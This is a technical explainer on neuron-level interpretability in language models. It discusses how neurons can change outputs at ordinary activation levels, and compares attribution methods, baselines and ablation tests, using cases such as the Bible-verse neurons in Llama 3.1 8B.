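# Neurons that affect a model's output without firing strongly, and why explanations built from top examples may miss them

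## What does it mean for a neuron to matter without firing strongly?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what the internal parts of a trained neural network respond to and which of them cause a given output. The smallest part that researchers commonly study is the neuron, a single number that the network computes for each piece of input. To explain a neuron, they usually run the network over a large body of text or images, collect the inputs that produce the neuron's most extreme values, and look for what those inputs have in common. If nearly all of the inputs concern reinforcement learning, researchers label the neuron a reinforcement learning neuron.

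People then apply the explanation to other inputs. Someone finds that the neuron helped produce a particular answer, looks up its explanation, and concludes that reinforcement learning had something to do with the answer. That conclusion is only safe if the neuron does the same thing on this input as on the inputs that activate it most extremely. A neural network's arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because a neuron can change an output a lot even when its own activation is ordinary.

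### Neurons and their signs

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each token predicts the next one. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer of the model adds to in turn. Each layer includes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes one token at a time. The MLP expands the stream into a longer list of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back into the stream. A neuron is one entry in that longer list, taken after the nonlinear function and before the projection. Its value on a given token is its activation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model that Meta released in 2024, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all.

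Neuron $i$ adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $a_i$ is its activation and $w_i$ is a direction fixed by training. Only $a_i$ changes from one token to the next.

In older models the nonlinearity turned every negative value into zero or something close to it, so a neuron was either more or less silent or positive. Most current language models use gated MLPs instead, in which the activation is a product of two factors:

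$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Both $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are weighted sums of the residual stream. Either can be negative, so the activation can be too, and a negative activation pushes the stream in the direction opposite to $w_i$. The sign of an activation is its polarity, and a neuron's two polarities can respond to different things. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose most negative activations fall on places in the Pacific Northwest (Portland, Puget Sound) and whose most positive ones fall on phrases such as "east coast". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied the same model answering questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"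 and found a layer-23 neuron that contributes through its negative activations. By rescaling that neuron alone, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

Even separating positive from negative activations can be too coarse. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope*, which presents a tool for browsing gated neurons, that a positive activation can come from two positive factors or two negative ones. Two positive factors can produce much larger values, because SiLU never drops below about −0.28, so a negative gate keeps the activation small unless $x_{\text{in}}$ is large in magnitude. Their example is a last-layer neuron of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose output direction matches the token "again". Its activation ranged from −5.12 to 3.48 over a corpus of about 20 million tokens. They saw no pattern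 in its largest positive values, the top two of which fell on "door" and the last piece of "volcanoes". The activations with a recognizable pattern came from two negative factors, often where "again" was the right next word or a plausible one, as after "once". None of these exceeded 1.58, so a tool that kept only the largest values would have missed them. This is a single neuron, interpreted by eye by researchers who were already looking for "again" because of its weights. A value of 1.58 may also still be high for this neuron, since the range alone doesn't show how often it reaches such values.

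### Strongly compared with what?

"The neuron fires strongly" can mean that its activation is a large number, that it is large for that neuron, or that it ranks near the top among all the neurons on the same token. A neuron can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, because neurons do not share a scale. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026), a search for neurons tied to particular people and places, normalises activations before comparing them because they "vary widely across layers and neurons". For example, an activation of 3 is ordinary for a neuron whose values routinely reach 10, but it still outranks an activation of 0.3, which is unusually high for a neuron that exceeds 0.1 on only one token in a hundred.

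When explanations are built from extreme inputs, whether a neuron fires strongly depends on how its activation compares with its own activations on other inputs, because researchers pick the extreme inputs that way. The activation quantile is the share of a reference corpus on which the same neuron takes a lower value. An activation at the 0.99 quantile is higher than the neuron's activation on 99% of the corpus, and anything above that is in its top percentile. On the negative side, firing strongly means a quantile close to zero. An ordinary activation lies in neither tail.

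An activation's quantile depends on the reference corpus. If a neuron responds to Python code, its activations on every line of a program will be in the top percentile when the corpus is web prose, but at ordinary quantiles when the corpus is GitHub.

A neuron's top percentile contains far more text than its top exemplars, the excerpts on which it reaches its most extreme values. Choi and colleagues rank excerpts by the neuron's highest activation in each, and show ten to twenty of the top ones to the language model that writes the description. They draw these from a third of a corpus that includes a million chat conversations, which is more than 300,000 excerpts. The top percentile would be over 3,000 excerpts, and twenty exemplars are less than one per cent of those. A neuron's activation could therefore be in its top percentile on text that looks nothing like its exemplars. Most of the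 discussion of "lower" activations concerns values below the top percentile, but the exemplars may be unrepresentative even within it.

### Contribution is a product

Whether a neuron mattered is a different sort of fact. It concerns an output, say the model's raw score for one possible next token (its logit), and asks how much of that score is due to the neuron. The common estimate multiplies the activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one nudges the activation:

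$$\text{contribution} \approx a \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

The formula is the first step of a Taylor expansion. If $f(a)$ is the output as a function of this one activation, then the exact effect of the neuron's activation, compared with zero, is $f(a) - f(0)$, and for a function that is close to a straight line this equals $a \cdot f'(a)$. One could measure $f(0)$ directly by rerunning the model with the neuron at zero. But that takes a run for every neuron, and *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites exactly this cost as its reason for using the product. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients of all neurons at once. (Zero is only one possible baseline, and there are better estimators than the plain gradient.)

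Activation is only one of the two factors. The other, the gradient, depends on the neuron's output direction $w_i$ and on everything that later layers do with it. If the neuron acts directly on a token's logit and we ignore the final normalisation, the gradient is the dot product of $w_i$ with the direction that represents that token. If $w_i$ is short, or at right angles to every direction that affects the output, the neuron has little or no effect even when it fires strongly. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore argues for weighting activations by the length of $w_i$, since magnitude alone shows how strongly a neuron responds to the input but not how much it influences later layers.

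The gradient also depends on which output quantity is measured. In their work on state capitals, Arora and colleagues compute attributions for the sum of the five highest logits. A neuron that raises all five logits equally gets a high score on this measure, even though it doesn't affect which of the five is highest. The same neuron on the same token would score zero if the target were the difference between two of those logits. Whether a neuron mattered is therefore always relative to a particular output quantity and a baseline.

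An invented example shows how far activation and contribution can diverge. Take two neurons on the same token.

| | Activation | By the neuron's own standards | Gradient of the output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.4 | ordinary (99th percentile is 1.2) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Neuron B | 6.0 | above its 99.9th percentile | 0.02 | 0.12 |

B fires more strongly than A in every sense. Its activation is larger, more unusual for that neuron, and higher-ranked on the token. But A's attribution is about eight times B's. A's top exemplars show only text on which its activation was at least three times its value here.

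The explanation may still hold. If A's exemplars are all about calendar dates and this token is faintly date-like, then 0.4 is a weaker response to the same thing, and "dates" is a fair account of what A contributed. The explanation fails only if A at 0.4 responds to something else. People who worry about top exemplars tend to conflate the claim that influential activations often lie below the top with the claim that those lower activations mean something different. The two claims need separate evidence.

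The top activations in this example still matter. If the gradient stayed at 2.5, A would contribute 3.0 at its 99th percentile, three times what it contributes here. But such tokens are rare. Suppose A is at 0.4 on thirty tokens out of a hundred and at 1.2 on one. Its contributions then add up to 30 on the ordinary tokens and 3 on the exceptional one. If activation fell off more steeply from its peak, or the gradient grew with activation, the exceptional token could contribute more than the ordinary ones combined, so the totals need to be measured. Oikarinen and Weng report in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that, in image models, the highest range of activation accounts for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect.

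A counting argument also implies that some influential neurons in language models must behave like A. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses gradient-based attribution to list the most important neurons for each prompt in a large set. It calls a neuron "always on" if it makes the list for more than 20% of prompts. If those prompts are also the reference corpus, a neuron can be above its 99th percentile on at most 1% of them and below its first percentile on at most another 1%. At least nine in ten of an "always on" neuron's appearances on the list therefore happen at ordinary values.

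The argument is sound but limited. It no longer holds with a different reference corpus, for the reason the Python neuron illustrates. A neuron that is always active may also be uninformative. If its activation is 2.0 on every prompt, a zero baseline will assign it a contribution each time, even though it carries no information about any of the prompts. Measured against its own mean, its contribution would be zero. Such a neuron matters without firing strongly, but an explanation of its content doesn't need to capture this kind of effect.

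### The Bible-verse neurons

A case from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, brought the problem to wider notice. In October 2024, the lab released Monitor, an interface where users chat with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and see which neurons were involved in a reply. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the neuron's top exemplars, and another sorts the neurons into clusters and labels each cluster.

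Monitor can select neurons by activation or by attribution. In activation mode, it divides a neuron's activation by that neuron's $1-10^{-5}$ quantile, the level it exceeds on about one token in 100,000, so a score near 1 means the activation is about as high as it ever gets. In attribution mode, it multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output token's log-probability. Activation mode therefore selects neurons like B, while attribution mode selects neurons like A and any others for which this product is large.

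Transluce's researchers asked the model "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?", a question it tended to get wrong. Attribution mode showed a cluster labeled "Bible verses" that activation mode had not shown. Their write-up of Monitor reports that setting 500 such neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy on 1,280 number comparisons from 55% to 76%. Setting random sets of neurons to zero gave accuracies between 54% and 57%.

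So the effect is real, and it does not come from damaging the network at random. Removing 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the total, raised performance from near chance to fair. The random sets are a weak control in one respect, because there was no particular reason to expect their neurons to influence the answer. Removing another 500 neurons with high attribution but quite different labels might have worked as well. We also can't conclude much about any single neuron from this result, because *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of removing 100 neurons together had the opposite sign from the sum of their individual effects in 90% of groups.

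The Bible-verse neurons could affect the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 because their label is accurate. Verse 9:11 comes after 9:8, so a model that relies on that ordering will rank 9.11 above 9.8. The neurons would then be responding to the decimals as verse-like numerals, though less strongly than they respond to scripture. But the researchers also allow that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In that case, the label describes only what activates the neurons most strongly, and the decimal comparison engages something else that the top examples never showed. Choi and colleagues, from the same lab, mention "bible" neurons that are active on text with no biblical content, and suggest that superposition (a network storing more concepts than it has neurons) could cause such misfirings. This is consistent with the polysemantic explanation but doesn't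 establish it. The improvement from 55% to 76% can't distinguish the two explanations, because setting a neuron to zero removes everything it was doing.

The evidence doesn't prove that the Bible-verse cluster is an instance of neuron A, because the Monitor write-up gives no quantiles for these neurons. Their absence from activation mode suggests that they were well below their one-in-100,000 level, or at least lower relative to it than the neurons that did appear. But a neuron can be at a third of that level and still be above its 99th percentile.

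Sandoval (2025) gives a competing explanation of the error in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a single-author preprint on the same model. He found that the answer depends on the format of the prompt, and is always wrong in a question-and-answer layout and always right in a plain one. When he copied the output of layer 10's attention (the part that moves information between tokens) from a run in the plain layout into a run in the failing one, the error disappeared. Copying the output of that layer's MLP fixed nothing. This is limited evidence, because the model erred on only two of the five pairs of numbers he tried, and the repair worked on one of those. His thousand runs per format add little, because he used a sampling temperature of zero, which removes the randomness. The two findings can both be true. The output of attention in layer 10 reaches the MLP neurons of every later layer, so the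 repair might work partly by changing what Bible-verse neurons receive.

Choi and colleagues describe the general problem in their report on the neuron descriptions, which Transluce published on 23 October 2024. They write that the behaviours they want to understand sometimes "depend on neuron activity in lower quantiles", and a footnote gives the example of highly attributed neurons whose activations lie outside the top percentile, on text that the descriptions might not cover. This is a remark by people who had been using the tool, and they don't count such neurons or list the behaviours. They leave the remedy, describing lower quantiles, to future work.

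When Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question, they still used the 2024 descriptions to interpret the 257 neurons that attribution identified. They picked by hand 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and based their account of the model's reasoning on those. This selection makes sense for showing that neurons can be interpretable at all, and they supported their account by changing the activations of the six clusters, which changed the answer for all but one. But attribution had also identified the other 234 neurons as influential. Some will be doing generic processing that needs no explanation. Others may have had descriptions that were accurate for their top exemplars but useless for Dallas. A few months later, the same team stopped using top exemplars as the main basis for description. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of neurons by the tokens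 that drive them and the outputs they change on the prompts under study.

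## How can such neurons be found?

Finding a neuron that matters at an ordinary activation requires knowing both the quantile of its activation and its contribution to the output. The quantile is easy to look up after running the model over a reference corpus once and recording how each neuron's values are distributed. The contribution is harder to get because measuring it directly is slow, and faster methods can wrongly attribute a large contribution to a neuron with an ordinary activation.

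### Ablation

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with a baseline value, rerunning the later layers, and recording how the output changes. If moving a neuron from 0.4 to zero lowers a logit by 1.0, the neuron contributed 1.0 to that logit relative to a baseline of zero. Because ablation reruns the later layers, it requires no assumption about how they respond.

But ablation takes one run per neuron. At a hundred runs a second, ablating every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on a single prompt takes an hour and a quarter, even if each is ablated only at the last token. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* scores neurons on ten million prompts. Ablating them all on that many prompts would take more than 1,400 years at the same rate.

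Ablating neurons one at a time can also miss important neurons because networks often have redundant ones, a problem that faster hardware wouldn't fix. The same paper describes six neurons, spread over six layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that favour words starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers set all six to zero on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The median divergence was 4.99, a drastic change, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly the same. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage because the neurons push in the same direction and five are enough, so ablating them one at a time would have missed all six.

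(These six may not be examples of influence at ordinary activations. "An" makes up well under one per cent of English text, so neurons devoted to it could be in their top percentile whenever it appears.)

### Gradients in place of reruns

The usual shortcut is the product of activation and gradient. For a baseline $a'$ that need not be zero, it becomes

$$\text{contribution} \approx (a - a') \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

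When $a'$ is the neuron's value on a contrasting input, researchers call this method attribution patching. Its estimate can be badly wrong if the output doesn't change linearly as the neuron's value moves from $a$ to $a'$.

Suppose an output rises one for one as a neuron's activation goes from 1 to 2, and is flat below 1 and above 2. At an activation of 3, the neuron's true contribution relative to zero is 1, but the gradient is zero, so the product of activation and gradient is also zero. At an activation of 1.1, the true contribution is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the product is 1.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, warn of both errors. They call the first saturation and say that the estimate overshoots in the second.

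In this example, both errors favour the moderate activation over the strong one. The product is larger at 1.1 than at 3, although the neuron contributes ten times as much at 3. Real responses need not have this shape, but many flatten out at the top, as a probability must when it approaches 1. A search that relies on plain gradients could therefore identify neurons as influential at ordinary activations where they have hardly any influence.

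How large the errors are depends on the network. For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and his co-authors used their own method to pick the ten most important filters in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. (A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image.) They removed the filters one at a time and compared the drop in the predicted label's score with several estimates. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured drop, while activation alone had a correlation of 0.07. The researchers caution that removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient, so the test favors gradient times activation.

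The same kind of estimate can fail completely on a language model. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. They built 100 pairs that differ only in who gives and who receives, copied activations from one sentence of each pair into the other, and measured the effect on the output. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects. These estimates were summed over all the dimensions of each MLP's output, and estimates for single neurons might be more accurate. Even so, the figure of 0.92 from an image classifier can't be assumed to hold for a deep language model.

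Integrated gradients deal with the curvature by taking the gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual activation, and averaging:

$$\text{IG}(a) = (a - a') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha (a - a')} d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over a few steps approximates the integral. With ten evenly spaced steps, the example above gives 0.9 at an activation of 3 and 0.11 at an activation of 1.1, close to the true values of 1 and 0.1.

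If only one neuron moves, the integral equals $f(a) - f(a')$ exactly, which is what ablation measures, but at ten passes per neuron it would take more compute. Moving many neurons together reduces the compute because each backward pass computes gradients for all of them. A neuron's score is then its share of a joint change, which may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

Dhamdhere and his co-authors proposed conductance, which gradually changes the network's input instead, say from a black image to the real one, and adds up the part of the output's change that flows through the neuron. Arora and colleagues call it arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, though recent benchmarks don't use it.

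### RelP

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed relevance patching, or RelP, to get better estimates from a single backward pass. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's value back through the network and divides it among the parts at each layer, keeping the total the same.

RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats certain quantities as constants, frozen at their values on this input. The MLP's nonlinearity is $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x \cdot \sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. RelP freezes $\sigma(x)$, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each layer reads it, and RelP freezes this divisor. It also freezes the attention weights, which determine how much information each token receives from each earlier one.

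Everything is now linear, except that a gated MLP still multiplies two weighted sums of the stream. With $\sigma(x_{\text{gate}})$ frozen at a constant $s$, a neuron's activation is

$$a = s \cdot x_{\text{gate}} \cdot x_{\text{in}}$$

To pass credit back from $a$, one multiplies each factor by the gradient of $a$ with respect to that factor. For both $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$, this gives $x_{\text{gate}} \cdot s \cdot x_{\text{in}}$, which is $a$. If $x_{\text{gate}} = 2$ and $x_{\text{in}} = 3$, then $s \approx 0.88$ and the activation is about 5.3, but the two factors together receive about 10.6. Each factor gets full credit for the product because the product would be zero if that factor were zero.

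This doubling happens at every gated MLP on the way back. A path through five of them would come out 32 times too large, and neurons in early layers, whose influence passes through many MLPs, would look far more important than they are. The half rule divides the gradient by two at each multiplication, so each factor in the example gets about 2.65 and the total is 5.3 again. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently and use the same name, prove that with this rule the scores of the residual stream at any one depth, summed over all tokens, equal the output quantity. Plain gradients don't guarantee this. The scores of one layer's neurons add up to only the part of the output quantity that passes through that layer's MLP.

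Even when RelP's total is correct, it can divide that total wrongly among neurons. A neuron may matter because it changes which earlier tokens the model attends to, but RelP freezes the attention weights and so gives the neuron no credit for this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, demonstrates this gap in a related technique that also freezes attention. In its example, the prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the analysis attributes this to the earlier "Sally" without explaining why the model attended to it. A neuron also gets too little credit when it keeps a later neuron silent by making the later neuron's gate strongly negative. The frozen $\sigma$ is then close to zero, so hardly any credit gets back to the earlier neuron.

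On the recipient task, RelP did much better than the plain gradient. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with the measured effects was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also found that RelP did better across the models they tried, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B.

### How the baseline decides the answer

None of these methods determines what to compare a neuron's activation with. Neuron A from the earlier example has an activation of 0.4 and a gradient of 2.5. Suppose its mean activation over a corpus is 0.38 and its activation on a contrasting input is 0.1.

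| Baseline | Value | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (0.4 − 0) × 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Its own mean | 0.38 | (0.4 − 0.38) × 2.5 | 0.05 |
| A contrasting input | 0.1 | (0.4 − 0.1) × 2.5 | 0.75 |

The neuron, token and gradient are the same in every row, but the scores differ by a factor of twenty. Comparing the activation with zero addresses what the output would be if the neuron were silent, while comparing it with the mean addresses what this activation adds beyond the neuron's usual one. Comparing it with the activation on a contrasting input addresses the narrower question of why the model responds differently to those two inputs.

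Some neurons are always on, so they look important against a baseline of zero but idle against a baseline of their own mean. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes a small set of such "keystone" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some in the MLPs and some in attention. Across the tokens of four different prompts, their activations are large on average and vary little relative to that average. These activations are strong compared with the rest of the layer but typical for these neurons, which nearly always fire strongly.

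The neuron-community paper has to treat neurons of this sort separately because it scores neurons against a baseline of zero. To test whether the six "an" neurons suffice, the researchers switched off every other MLP neuron in the same six layers except four that are "always on". With only ten of the 86,016 neurons left on, the model's predictions barely changed (the median divergence was 0.053). Three of those four are also among the twelve neurons that Arora and colleagues excluded from their circuits by hand.

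For checking explanations, the mean is usually a better baseline than zero because it leaves out such constant effects. A contrasting input is better still when the relevant contrast is known, but the comparison misses whatever the two inputs share. For example, a neuron that signals "a verb comes next" has the same activation after "The parents" as after "The parent", so it scores zero in that comparison, even though the model may well need it to produce a verb.

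### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

The best evidence that attribution can pick out the right neurons in a language model comes from tests of subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues used four sets of sentence beginnings, such as "The secretaries near the cars", in which the subject determines whether the verb should be "have" or "has". They paired each beginning with a copy in which the subject's number was switched. The output quantity was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the other. They scored the neurons of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 300 pairs per set, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 held-out pairs.

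Write $m(M)$ for the average logit difference in the full model $M$, $m(C)$ for the average when only the circuit $C$ runs normally and every other neuron sits at its mean, $m(\bar{C})$ for the reverse, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the average with every neuron at its mean. Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

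A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference for the right verb. Completeness should be 0, which means that removing the circuit eliminates the preference. The completeness test can reveal whether the circuit missed a second set of neurons with the same function, because the preference would then persist after the circuit was removed.

About 200 neurons chosen by RelP were enough for near-perfect scores on both, counting a neuron separately at each token. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, and took ten backward passes instead of one. The choice of unit mattered even more than the choice of method. When Arora and colleagues used the MLP's output after the projection instead of the neurons, the circuits were about a hundred times larger.

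The circuit can be as small as 200 neurons partly because the neurons outside it keep their average values over the dataset. Those averages already contain everything the sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The small circuit doesn't show that the model could form these sentences with the other neurons switched off, although Arora and colleagues report that their main comparisons came out the same way with zero ablation.

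They also scored the neurons without the twin sentences, against a baseline of zero, and again found small, faithful circuits. The output quantity was still the difference between two verb forms, which cancels any equal effect on both. This partly replaces a contrasting input, which helps explain why a zero baseline worked here despite the example of neuron A.

RelP's advantage is less clear for larger components. Arora and colleagues tested it on a public benchmark for finding the connections between attention heads and MLPs that are responsible for a behaviour. The error score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes. On Llama 3.1, RelP and the plain gradient with a contrasting baseline both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. The two variants of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection scored 0.74. The gradient to a whole MLP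 may be less noisy than the gradient to a single neuron. GPT-2 Large may also be an unusually bad case for plain gradients.

None of this shows how strongly the 200 neurons were firing. The subject of the sentence is a plural noun, and plural nouns are common, so many of the activations might be unremarkable. Arora and colleagues inspected the top exemplars and descriptions of one circuit's neurons, but without quantiles, those don't show whether the neurons were firing strongly.

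### Selecting by activation instead

A simpler method is to keep only the neurons that fire most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues tried this as a baseline for their own method, which replaces a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a separately trained network in which only a few features are active on any given token. In an 18-layer research model, they tried a range of thresholds, each time setting every neuron below the threshold to zero.

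Higher activations were increasingly interpretable, as judged by automated scoring. But raising the threshold for which activations to keep also removes more of what the model computes, and the interpretable activations alone were not enough to keep the model working. At every trade-off between sparsity, interpretability and accuracy, the thresholded neurons did substantially worse than the transcoders.

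This is evidence that weaker activations matter in bulk, but it's less convincing than it seems. The same threshold applied to all neurons, although their activations have different scales, so a neuron with a small range could have been set to zero even at its own maximum. Setting thousands of neurons to zero at once also puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, which could spoil the output by itself. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen and colleagues selected neurons only this way and never by attribution. A poor result for strongly firing neurons is little evidence of how well-chosen neurons would perform.

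Other comparisons have also found activation to be a worse guide to importance than attribution. Ameisen and colleagues removed every transcoder feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the output, as estimated by their attribution method, predicted the effect of removing it better than its activation did. Dhamdhere and his co-authors ranked filters by several measures and trained small image classifiers on the top few from each ranking. Averaged over four sets of five labels, classifiers using five filters were 47% accurate when the filters were chosen by activation, 57% when chosen by gradient times activation and 69% when chosen by conductance. These results concern features and filters, but the reason for them also applies to neurons, since activation is only one of the two factors in a contribution. Activation doesn't determine the contribution's sign, so a neuron with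 a positive activation may lower the logit that one is trying to explain.

### A screening procedure

The pieces above combine into a procedure for finding neurons that have a large effect at an ordinary activation. This procedure is not a published method, so its cut-offs are guesses.

1. Run the model over a reference corpus and store about 25 signed quantiles for each neuron, with extra ones near both ends. For Llama 3.1 8B this comes to some 11 million numbers, which fit on any laptop. The corpus should resemble the prompts of interest, since the quantiles depend on it.
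2. Choose an output quantity, preferably a difference between two logits, and a baseline, preferably the mean or a contrasting input. Compute every neuron's attribution on the prompts with RelP, and keep the sign.
3. Look up the quantile of each activation, and sort the neurons into a table by quantile and attribution.
4. Take the neurons with high attribution and ordinary quantiles, and ablate them using the same baseline as in step 2.

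| | Below the 1st or above the 99th percentile | In between |
|---|---|---|
| High attribution | Influential and firing strongly | **Influential at an ordinary activation** |
| Low attribution | Firing strongly with little effect | Everything else |

Researchers have to choose a threshold for high attribution. In their work on state capitals, Arora and colleagues kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of the output quantity.

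The number of neurons in the bold cell is easy to misread. By definition, a neuron's activation is between its 1st and 99th percentiles on 98% of the corpus. If attribution were unrelated to quantile, and the prompts were typical of the corpus, 98% of the highly attributed neurons would land in that cell. Suppose 60% do. Then most of the influential neurons have ordinary activations, but neurons in the tails are still twenty times as common among the influential ones as they are in general (40% against 2%). Reporting only one of these facts would be misleading. It would also help to report each cell's share of the total attribution, since a few strongly firing neurons could outweigh many ordinary ones.

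Step 4 uses ablation because gradient errors are especially likely to affect this cell. RelP removes some of these errors, but its scores still describe a partly frozen network. It's best to ablate the whole group first, alongside a control group of neurons with similar quantiles and low attribution, and then split the group into smaller ones. Ablating only single neurons would miss redundant neurons, whose effect others can replace. It can also overstate the total effect, because when two neurons matter only in combination, removing either one destroys the entire effect, and the individual results add up to twice the total.

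Sometimes removing a neuron with a high attribution changes nothing. The attribution may be wrong, or the neuron may have contributed and something else took over once it was gone. Ameisen and colleagues mention that components that were inactive in the original run can become active after an ablation and dampen its effect. A gradient doesn't include this backup behaviour because it describes the response to a tiny change. One can test for a backup by holding the later MLP and attention outputs at their original values during the ablation. If the effect then appears, there was a backup. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because holding the later layers fixed also blocks any influence the neuron has through them.

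There seems to be no published count, for any language model, of how many highly attributed neurons fall in the bold cell, but the neuron-community paper allows a lower bound. It keeps the top five neurons in each of 30 layers, or 150 per prompt, and finds 17 that are "always on". By the earlier counting argument, which takes those prompts as the reference corpus, each of the 17 makes the list with an ordinary activation on at least 18% of the prompts. That is about three of the 150 places on an average prompt, or 2%. A zero baseline also inflates the attribution of these neurons the most, so even this figure might shrink if attribution were measured against the mean. The other 98% of places could fall in either column.

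## How much of a neuron's effect lies below its top activations?

Neuron A in the earlier example made its largest contributions on the tokens that activated it most strongly, but most of its total contribution came from ordinary tokens because they were far more common. The effect on a single input helps explain one output, while the total over all inputs helps explain the neuron by showing how much of its influence the top exemplars don't cover. Even when ordinary activations account for a large share of that total, they may never decide an output, because each contribution may be too small to notice.

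### What the shape of the distribution implies

Suppose that a neuron's effect is its activation times a constant gradient, with a baseline of zero, and that its activations are never negative. (For a gated neuron, one can use the magnitudes.) Let $Q(u)$ be the activation that the neuron exceeds on a fraction $u$ of inputs, so that $Q(0.01)$ is its 99th percentile. The share of the total effect that comes from the top fraction $p$ of inputs is then

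$$S(p) = \frac{\int_0^p Q(u)\,du}{\int_0^1 Q(u)\,du}$$

The gradient cancels, and so does the neuron's scale. Only the shape of the distribution is left.

In an exponential distribution, inputs become rarer by the same factor with each further unit of activation. Measured in units of the mean, the neuron exceeds $a$ on a fraction $e^{-a}$ of inputs, so $Q(u) = \ln(1/u)$. The denominator is 1, and

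$$S(p) = \int_0^p \ln(1/u)\,du = p\left(1 + \ln\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives 5.6%. The average effect in the top percentile is 5.6 times the overall average, but more than 94% of the total effect comes from inputs below that percentile. Half the total comes from the top 19% of inputs.

A half-normal distribution, which describes the magnitude of a normally distributed value, has a thinner tail. The top fraction $p$ accounts for a share $e^{-z^2/2}$ of the total, where $p$ is the probability that the magnitude exceeds $z$ standard deviations. The top 1% starts at $z = 2.58$ and accounts for 3.6%. A Pareto distribution has a much heavier tail, with $Q(u)$ proportional to $u^{-1/\alpha}$ and a share of $p^{1-1/\alpha}$. A lower tail index $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. When $\alpha = 1.5$, the share is $p^{1/3}$, so the top 1% accounts for 21.5%.

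| Distribution of activations | Top 1%, baseline zero | Top 10%, baseline zero | Top 1%, baseline mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 3.6% | 25.9% | 4.3% |
| Exponential | 5.6% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 21.5% | 46.4% | 26.7% |
| Zero on 90% of inputs, exponential on the rest | 33.0% | 100% | 17.7% |

The last row shows that the share of a neuron's effect in its top percentile depends as much on how often the neuron is silent as on the tail of its activations. If a neuron is silent on 90% of inputs, its top percentile contains a tenth of the inputs on which it is active. If it is silent on more than 99%, its top percentile contains its whole effect relative to zero.

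The last column uses the distance from the neuron's mean instead of its activation. This changes the share little for the first three distributions but nearly halves it for the mostly silent neuron, because each input on which that neuron is silent now counts as a small deviation from the mean. Deviations above and below a mean always add up to the same amount, so with a constant gradient and a mean baseline, exactly half of any neuron's total absolute effect comes from inputs on which it is below its mean.

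The baseline matters most for neurons that are always on. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 plus an exponential part that averages 0.2. Measured from zero, its top 1% of activations account for 1.4% of the total, barely more than the 1% an even split would give. Measuring from the mean removes the constant 2.0, and the share is 6.3% again.

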